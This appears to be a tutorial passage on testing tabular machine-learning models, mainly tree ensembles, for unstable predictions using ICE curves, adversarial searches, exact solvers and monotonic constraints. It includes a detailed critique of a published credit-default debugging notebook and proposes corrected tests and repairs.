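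Once a search has found a large change in the prediction, the analyst can simplify the altered row by restoring features to their original values one at a time. If 28 features have changed, perhaps only two matter. The analyst can also repeatedly halve the altered row's distance to the prototype row, as long as the prediction stays changed, to get closer to the point where the prediction jumps.

New ICE curves through the altered row then show how the prediction changes around it. They might show a spike a few dollars wide, or the edge of a broad region that contains many real rows.

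### What each search method can establish

When a search finds a large change, the analyst can confirm it with one prediction. Search methods differ in how much computation they need and in what the analyst can conclude if they find no large change.

| Method | Cost | Meaning of an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive grid | Kᵈ predictions for K values of d features | No large change at the grid points |
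| Random sampling | One prediction per draw | Large changes probably fill only a small share of the permitted set |
| Black-box optimisation | Often thousands of predictions per row | No proof of stability |
| Gradient search | Often only ten or so steps per row | No proof of stability |
| Exact solver for tree ensembles | From a fraction of a second to hours | No such change exists in the set searched |
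| Monotonicity test on a simpler copy | Fitting the copy and solving it | No proof for the original model |

A grid with 50 values per feature takes 2,500 predictions for two features and 15.6 billion for six. A grid can be exact for a tree ensemble if it has a point in every region between thresholds. The invented loan ensemble has two income thresholds and one for the debt ratio, so six predictions cover every input. But an ensemble with 20 thresholds for each of 28 features would have about 10³⁷ regions.

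If none of n random draws from the permitted set changes the prediction by a large amount, the analyst can be 95% confident that inputs causing such changes make up less than about 3/n of the set, though an applicant could still fall in that share.

Gradient searches follow the slope of the model's loss, a measure of its error. Djilani and colleagues use a version called CAPGD, which takes these steps:

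1. Compute how the loss changes with each feature, including a penalty for broken relations.
2. Move each feature a short way in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Bring the row back within the distance limit and repair broken relations.
4. Repeat, adjusting the step size according to progress.

This needs a useful slope, so it doesn't work on tree ensembles.

Black-box methods need only the model's predictions. MOEVA, an evolutionary search, keeps a population of altered rows and repeatedly combines and changes them. It favours rows that move the prediction towards a mistake, stay close to the prototype row and satisfy the relations. *GeCo* (2021) also uses a genetic algorithm, partly because such algorithms work with any classifier and handle complicated constraints easily.

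A monotonicity test checks whether predictions move in the wrong direction. If higher income should never raise the predicted risk, the search maximises f(x′) − f(x) over changes that only increase income. Any rising section of an ICE curve for income is a violation. The method in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) approximates a black-box model with a simpler model and uses verification software to search the simpler model for violations. In tests on 90 models, it found violations more effectively than undirected testing. Violations found this way still have to be checked on the original model, and the simpler model may lack some of the original's violations.

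### Tests that give opposite answers

Recent benchmarks show how much the result can depend on the search. Djilani and colleagues tested models that detect phishing websites, first with CAPGD alone and then with CAPGD followed by MOEVA. The table gives the percentage of phishing sites that each model still recognised.

| Model | Original inputs | After CAPGD | After CAPGD and MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
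| TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| STG | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 54.4 | 47.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Random forest | 95.9 | not applicable | 48.3 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 97.4 | not applicable | 16.3 |

With the same permitted changes, TabICL looks the most robust after the gradient search and one of the least robust after the evolutionary search. Even the evolutionary result is not the worst case, since raising the number of MOEVA iterations from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both TabICL and TabPFNv2 on this dataset. On the credit data, extra iterations made no meaningful difference.

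Altered rows that cause errors in one model can also cause errors in another. On the credit data, XGBoost classified 10.3% of the positive class correctly when the search targeted it directly, and 10.2% when given rows altered to cause errors in the VIME neural network. With rows from the more robust STG network, it classified 58.5% correctly, so the result depends heavily on the source model. An analyst can still use a neural network's gradients this way to look for weak points in a tree ensemble.

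In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions from four features. They ran several black-box methods on 1,000 rows and made the altered rows follow basic rules, such as one category per field.

| Search | Accuracy afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | |
| ZOO | 99.3% | 2.2 seconds |
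| Boundary Attack | 90.1% | 422 seconds |
| HopSkipJump | 57.3% | 196 seconds |
| A2PM | 11.3% | 0.17 seconds |

ZOO estimates slopes from small differences in predictions, which probably explains why it found nothing on a model with flat steps. The choice of method also affects the overall verdict. Silva and colleagues give the model a robustness score of 65 out of 100 when they average over the methods, but 13 when they use only the strongest. Adding another method that finds nothing raises the average and makes the model look safer.

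However, the accuracy of 11.3% may mostly show how strongly the model relies on two of the four features, the network protocol and the connection state, so it isn't clear evidence of input instability. These are the two categorical features, and the plausibility limit is wide enough for both to change. A2PM was free to change them often.

Zeng and colleagues found an even larger gap on credit card fraud. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a model ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment. XGBoost scored 0.774 after Square Attack, which flipped fewer than one decision on average, and 0.002 after HopSkipJump. The test sets held only about ten frauds each, so the first score is imprecise. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed limit on how far it can move an input, so larger changes may explain part of the gap.

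### Proving that no large change exists

If a trial-and-error search finds no permitted change that moves the prediction substantially, one may still exist, and a different starting point or a larger search budget might find it. An exact method can prove that no such change exists. This is possible for a tree ensemble because its prediction is constant between split thresholds.

The loan applicant has an income of $3,030 and a debt ratio of 0.39. If income can change by up to $20 and the debt ratio by up to 0.02, only two of the model's thresholds lie within these limits, $3,020 for income and 0.4 for the debt ratio. They divide the permitted inputs into four regions. The model predicts 0.15 in three of them and 0.25 in the fourth, so four predictions are enough to show that no permitted change moves the prediction by more than 0.10.

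Real ensembles have too many regions to list, so exact tools translate the trees into equations and yes-or-no variables for a solver, which can discard large groups of regions at once. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, which grow exponentially with model size.

Chandra and colleagues use such a solver to find what they call glitches, where a prediction falls and rises again, or rises and falls, as one feature increases slightly. If x⁻, x and x⁺ differ only in that feature and are in increasing order, the size of the glitch is

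$$\frac{\min\big(|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\; |f(x)-f(x^+)|\big)}{|x^+ - x^-|}$$

A sharp change in the prediction over a small range of inputs appears on an ICE curve as a narrow spike or dip. In a model that predicts breast cancer from cell measurements, a solver found a tiny range in which the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then recovered as the cells became more irregular. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

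For a classifier with 22 features, the solver found glitches in 12 and proved that the other 10 had none above a very small minimum size. It averaged about 29 seconds per feature. Finding the largest glitch in a whole model was harder, and the solver reached its 5,000-second time limit on five of the 15 models.

A model without glitches can still be unstable. The loan ensemble's prediction never rises with income, so it has no glitch in income, but it falls by 0.22 over one $40 range. The solver also chooses the values of all the other features, so it may find a glitch far from any real row unless the analyst restricts the search to a region with data.

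*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that counterexamples to strict robustness are inevitable if a decision depends on a continuous feature, because two inputs can lie arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the boundary. A search of the whole input space is therefore more informative if it measures how far the prediction moves, or how much of the space is affected.

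The XCount tool by Naik and colleagues counts the regions from which a small change in chosen features moves the prediction by more than a set amount. In their experiments, they set XCount to return a count within 10% of the true number with at least 90% confidence. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best tool. It solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and an ensemble of 500 trees with a depth of six can have up to 31,500 threshold tests. Checking the neighbourhood of one row is usually much easier because most thresholds lie outside it.

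A proof covers one trained model and one permitted set, so every refit needs a new proof. The proof doesn't have to include every relation between features. Leaving out the instalment formula makes the permitted set larger, and if the larger set contains no big change, neither does the smaller one. If the solver finds a big change, the analyst has to check whether that row satisfies the formula.

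Solvers of this kind can also give a useful answer when they run out of time. They track the largest change found so far and an upper limit on how large the change could be. If these are 0.08 and 0.15, the true maximum lies between them, and a lender that can tolerate a change of 0.15 needs no further search for that applicant.

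## A credit default model tested with curves and searches

In a notebook published with the team at the software company H2O.ai, Hall (2019) trained a model to predict credit card defaults and applied several of these methods to it. He looked for weaknesses using PD and ICE curves, searches over altered rows, and random inputs. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, call this kind of work model debugging, the art and science of understanding and fixing problems in machine-learning models. The notebook is old and doesn't use ALE, but it contains all the code and many of the results, so we can check its conclusions against its own numbers.

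### The data and the model

The data cover 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. The 23 features are the credit limit, four demographic features, and six months of repayment statuses, bills and payments. Amounts are in New Taiwan dollars. Hall notes that American lenders would not normally put demographic features in such a model, and includes them only as an example.

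The most important feature is PAY_0, the repayment status in September, the latest month. A 1 means one month late, a 2 two months late, and so on, while −1 means the customer paid on time. The data also contain the codes −2 and 0, which the description in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) doesn't define. In a later teaching notebook on the same data, Hall (2020) labels −2 "no consumption" and 0 "use of revolving credit". "No consumption" can't be literally right, because one customer in that notebook has a −2 in all six months and bills of up to 65,993. That customer's payments nearly always match the previous month's bill, so "paid in full", the lowest status listed in *AICO* (2025), may be closer.

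The model is an XGBoost tree ensemble trained on 20,946 customers and tested on the other 9,054. It has a monotonic constraint on every feature, so the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as that feature increases. Hall took each direction from the sign of the feature's correlation with default. For PAY_0 the correlation is 0.32, so a rising curve makes sense. For April's bill it is −0.005, and chance alone produces correlations of about 0.006 with 30,000 rows. The constraint nevertheless prevents a higher April bill from raising the predicted risk, although a customer who has used more of the same credit limit might well be more likely to default.

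The model's AUC on the test customers is 0.781. Hall also used those customers to decide when to stop adding trees, which inflates the AUC. The effect is probably small, because the test AUC was already 0.7806 fifty rounds before it peaked at 0.7815.

### The curve for the latest repayment status

Hall computed the PD curve for PAY_0 on the test customers, and included a missing value and delays of up to ten months.

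| PAY_0 | Average predicted default |
|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 |
| −2 | 0.165 |
| −1 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.557 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.557 |

The average more than doubles between one and two months late. The monotonic constraint doesn't prevent this, because it controls the direction of a step but not its size.

Part of the rise is surely justified. *AICO* tests which features matter in the same data and finds that past late payments strongly predict default, with recent ones counting most. Hall still suspects that the model relies too heavily on PAY_0. His evidence is the log loss, an error measure that equals −ln(1 − p) for a customer who paid, where p is the predicted probability of default. Changing everyone's PAY_0 from 0 to 2 raises the average loss of the customers who paid from 0.17 to 0.81. But any change that raises all the predictions must raise the loss of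 those customers, and this one also lowers the average loss of the customers who defaulted from 1.52 to 0.48. A better check would compare the average prediction for customers whose PAY_0 really was 2 with the share of them who defaulted.

Above 2, the curve is flat and there are few customers to learn from. Hall considers it reasonable for the constrained model to apply its prediction for a two-month delay to longer delays. The flat stretch may also hide a decline in the data. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, point out that observed default rates do not always rise with the length of a delay. Lenders often sell very late accounts to collection agencies that pursue payment aggressively, and people with a record of default have trouble getting credit, so few of them appear in the data.

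The model's treatment of missing values is a clearer problem. The training data had none, so the model had no basis for handling them, and it gives a customer with no PAY_0 value the same prediction as one with the best status. Hall calls the model robust to missing values at one point but worries about the same result a few paragraphs later. The worry is right because losing a customer's most important record should not make that customer look safe, even though the curve stays in order.

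An ALE curve with one bin between each pair of neighbouring codes would estimate the step from 1 to 2 using only the customers who were actually two months late. The PD step of 0.295 also includes all customers with good records, and at least three-quarters of customers were not late in any given month. ALE would also give a local effect for every test customer, while Hall drew ICE curves for only eleven, those with the lowest and highest predictions and one at each decile in between.

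### Customer 18421

Customer 18421's ICE curve covers the widest range of the eleven, so Hall used her as the prototype row for a search. She is 24, has a credit limit of 40,000, and receives monthly bills of around 20,000, of which she pays between 800 and 1,700. She was two months late in September and later defaulted.

The search tried ten values for each of four features: PAY_0, PAY_3 (the status in July) and the payments made in September and August. That makes 10,000 altered rows.

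| Change to the row | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| None | 0.595 |
| PAY_0 alone from 2 to −2 | 0.151 |
| Lowest prediction in the search | 0.027 |
| Highest prediction in the search | 0.609 |

PAY_0 alone accounts for 0.444 of the 0.568 drop from the original prediction to the lowest one. This is not evidence of input instability, because going from two months late to the best possible status is a large change, and a better repayment record should lower the predicted risk. Her prediction at one month late would be more informative, but the notebook does not print it.

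The lowest predictions also come from rows that could hardly exist. In one of them, customer 18421 pays 634,199 in September. Her August bill was 20,018 and the search leaves her September bill at 19,012, so she would have had to spend about 633,000 on the card in the same month. (A payment above the credit limit isn't impossible in itself. The data include one of 1,684,259, although the highest limit is 1,000,000.)

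The grid causes this because its values for the September payment jump from 0 to about 105,700, and those for August jump from 0 to about 147,100. As a result, 9,900 of the 10,000 rows contain a payment of more than 100,000. Three-quarters of real customers paid 5,006 or less in September, but the search never tried a payment of 1,000 or 3,000. The grid's repayment statuses also include no whole numbers. This matters less, because the model's predictions change mostly at points halfway between codes, so it treats 1.43 much like 1.

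Hall concludes from the ICE curves that strong interactions with PAY_0 are unlikely. But after the search he reports interactions between PAY_0 and the two payments, where large payments don't reduce the predicted risk of customers who are very late. He suggests that these combinations may not occur in the data. That is plausible, given how many rows in the search are unrealistic, but it doesn't fully explain the contradiction, because the ICE curves were already not parallel. The riskiest customer's curve starts at 0.785, so it can rise by at most 0.215, less than half the rise for customer 18421.

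Some of that difference could come from the probability scale, so it helps to convert the printed values to log-odds. On that scale, the eleven curves rise by 0.03 to 0.13 between −2 and −1. Without an interaction, all eleven would rise equally. The differences are small, and the printed values stop before the large steps at 1 and 2, so we can't tell how strong the interaction is where it would matter most. A second-order ALE surface for PAY_0 and the September payment could show this. Its bin edges could include the payment quartiles (1,000, 2,100 and 5,006).

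A further search varies age, sex, education and marital status. Hall describes its prototype row as a relatively young married man with a graduate education. But the notebook displays customer 7411, a married man of 52 with a university education, and the code runs the search on customer 6219. Hall concludes that the model would predict more risk if customers became older, more often male or more often married. The constraints had already fixed all three directions, based on correlations no stronger than 0.04, so no search could have found the opposite.

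### A million random rows on one line

The last test in the notebook feeds the model a million random rows. The code draws each feature's values uniformly from a range that extends a third beyond the lowest and highest values in the test data. These rows should include combinations that a planned search would miss.

A misplaced line of code resets the random seed inside the loop over features, so every feature gets the same sequence of random numbers, as the printed rows show. If the first number puts a row's credit limit 93% of the way along its range, that row's age, bills, payments and repayment statuses are also 93% of the way along theirs.

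| Feature | Range | First row | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.67 to 2.66 | 2.520 | 1.300 | 1.036 |
| Education | 0 to 7.98 | 7.418 | 2.525 | 1.468 |
| Marital status | 0 to 3.99 | 3.709 | 1.262 | 0.734 |
| PAY_0 | −2.66 to 10.64 | 9.704 | 1.548 | −0.214 |
| Position in the range | | 93.0% | 31.6% | 18.4% |

All million rows therefore lie on one straight line through the 23-dimensional space, from the corner where every feature is low to the corner where every feature is high. Late customers on this line always have high credit limits and make very large payments. The printed rows with a PAY_0 of about 2.2 have a limit of around 493,000 and a September payment of around 427,000. No row resembles customer 18421, who was late, had a low limit and paid little. Many rows also get the same prediction, because the prediction changes only where the line crosses a threshold.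 For example, the three lowest predictions are all 0.003226.

Hall ran the test a second time with missing values. According to the plot, 33% of the values are missing, but the code removes 15%. About 98% of these rows lose at least one value, so they no longer lie on the line, but their remaining values are unchanged.

Resetting the seed happens to give both runs the same underlying rows, so they can be compared pair by pair. In the first row, removing two of the six bills raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.70. Hall's plot hides these pairs because it sorts each set of predictions separately, but he correctly concludes that missing values can move predictions in either direction.

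Moving the seed above the loop would make the features independent, but the rows would still be unrealistic. Only about 20% of the range for a repayment status lies at 0 or below, so about 64 rows in a million would have no late payment in any of the six months. A better search would draw real customers at random and change a few of their features within plausible limits.

### A corrected sequence of tests

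The same model could go through the following tests:

1. Split the customers into three groups, one for training, one for deciding when to stop and one for testing. Choose the direction of each constraint from knowledge of lending, and leave a feature unconstrained if the direction is unclear.
2. Write down the permitted changes, such as one repayment code or 10% of a payment, and the relations between bills and payments. The bank records the repayment status itself, so recording errors and real delays are more likely than false claims by customers.
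3. Move every test customer's PAY_0 up and down by one code, and sort the customers by the larger change in their prediction. With the original predictions, this takes 27,162 predictions.
4. Draw ICE curves for the customers at the top of the list and for a few random ones. Compute the ALE steps and the spread of the local effects.
5. Search for the largest change that several features can cause together, within the permitted limits.
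6. Compare predictions with actual defaults on both sides of each steep step.
7. Refit the model with new samples and new seeds, and repeat steps 3 and 5.
8. Test missing and out-of-range values separately.

The constraints make step 5 much easier than it would be for most tree ensembles. If a prediction can only rise with PAY_0 and only fall with payments, the highest prediction within a set of limits must occur where PAY_0 is at its upper limit and payments are at their lower limits. The lowest prediction occurs where these are reversed. Two predictions per customer therefore give the exact range, even if all 23 features change at once. Hall could have used two rows instead of 10,000. His results are consistent with this, since the highest predictions have very late statuses and no payments, and the lowest have the best statuses and huge payments. If some combinations within the limits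 are impossible, the true range may be narrower but cannot be wider. This method does not cover missing values, because the constraints do not apply to them.

Step 7 is necessary because the notebook examines only one trained model. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives some idea of how often refitted models disagree on the same dataset. Its ensembles of 101 logistic regressions, which abstain when their members disagree too much, abstained for 2.1% of women and 2.5% of men. When each of the 101 members was an ensemble of 41 models, both figures fell to 0.4%. Logistic regression is much simpler than Hall's model, whose trees can be up to 15 levels deep, so these figures may understate how often refits of his model would disagree.

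The number of customers tested matters more than the order of the steps. In his later notebook, Hall tests a different tree ensemble, without monotonic constraints, on only two customers. For the one with the lowest predicted risk, changing PAY_0 from 0 to two months late raises the prediction from 0.038 to 0.589. He calls this jump problematic, then says the model appears stable on these tests, and adds that four test cases are "woefully inadequate" for a real model. The altered data still show the customer paying 50,012 in September, which doesn't fit well with being two months late.

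### Repairs

What to repair depends on which test fails. If customers who are two months late default about as often as the model predicts, flattening the PAY_0 curve would only make the model less accurate. Hall suggests editing the finished model to reduce its reliance on PAY_0, but the notebook doesn't show that the model relies on it too much.

A correct monotonic constraint prevents the model from ever rating a customer as safer because of a longer delay. Such constraints also make the exact search above possible. Chen and Ye recommend a second type, which compares two features. For example, a recent credit inquiry should add at least as much risk as an old one when the customer has had the same number of each. For the card data, this could mean that an extra month's delay in September must count at least as much as one in June when the two statuses are equal. Their method trains a neural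 network with a separate curve for each feature, penalises slopes in the wrong direction, and increases the penalty until no violations remain. On two credit datasets, it was as accurate as an unrestricted network. Neither type limits the size of a jump, and a constraint in the wrong direction introduces an error that every refit will share.

Regularisation, which keeps a model simpler than the data would allow, is a better remedy for doubtful interactions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) tests two shallow XGBoost models on the card data. It reports a test AUC of 0.772 for one with single-split trees, which can't contain interactions, and 0.774 for one that allows interactions only between pairs of features. Both used only the 18 repayment, bill and payment features. Hall's model reached 0.781 with more features and a different split of the data, so the comparison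 is rough, but it suggests that complex interactions add little accuracy here. A shallow model's predictions can still jump sharply at two months late, because a single split can cause the jump.

New features might reduce the reliance on PAY_0. In the later notebook, Hall added the standard deviation of each customer's bills, and the AUC rose from 0.7804 to 0.7825. He allowed deeper trees at the same time, so the new feature may not have caused the increase. The jump from 0.038 to 0.589 comes from this improved model. He expects the ratio of debt to income to help more, but the dataset doesn't include it.

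Input checks are the right fix for the missing status. The system should return no score when PAY_0 is missing, or send the case to a person. It can also reject codes that don't exist and flag payments that don't fit the bills, which would catch nearly every row from the grid search. The rules need testing on real records first, because some changes that seem impossible do happen. Customer 18421 went from 0 in August to two months late in September.

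One of Hall's proposals, replacing suspicious values with missing ones when the system scores a customer, would make matters worse. For customer 18421, a missing PAY_0 lowers the prediction from 0.595 to 0.151, so the safeguard would make a risky customer look safe. His other proposal, adding missing values during training, is more promising because the model would at least learn from them. But if training removes values at random, the model learns to treat a missing value as uninformative, which may be wrong for customers who have a reason to leave something out.

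Monitoring can show when a known weakness starts to matter. Hall recommends recording the rows found by the search and watching for similar ones. Since most of those rows can't occur, it would be more useful to track how many applications have missing values, how many customers have each repayment status, and how many would cross the decision threshold if their status changed by one code. Accuracy also needs tracking by group, because the overall AUC can stay the same while the model gets worse for one group of customers. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) divides a model's AUC into contributions from clusters of customers and uses the card data as a case study.

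Human review suits customers for whom there is little evidence behind the model's prediction or its predictions conflict. Hall suggests it for the few customers who are more than two months late. Disagreement between refits is another reason to refer a case. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) tests ensembles of neural networks that abstain when their members disagree, which leaves those cases for someone else to decide. It reports no inconsistent predictions on its tabular datasets in 276 comparisons between pairs of ensembles.

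A simpler benchmark model can also select cases for review. In the later notebook, Hall compares the tree ensemble with a penalised linear model and finds 387 customers, out of roughly 8,900, for whom the linear model was right and the ensemble wrong. Most of their predictions were close to the threshold. He does not count the opposite cases, which a lender would also have to look at if it reviewed every disagreement. Reviewers also need information that the model lacks, such as current income. If they see only the same 23 features, there is little reason to expect them to do better than the model.
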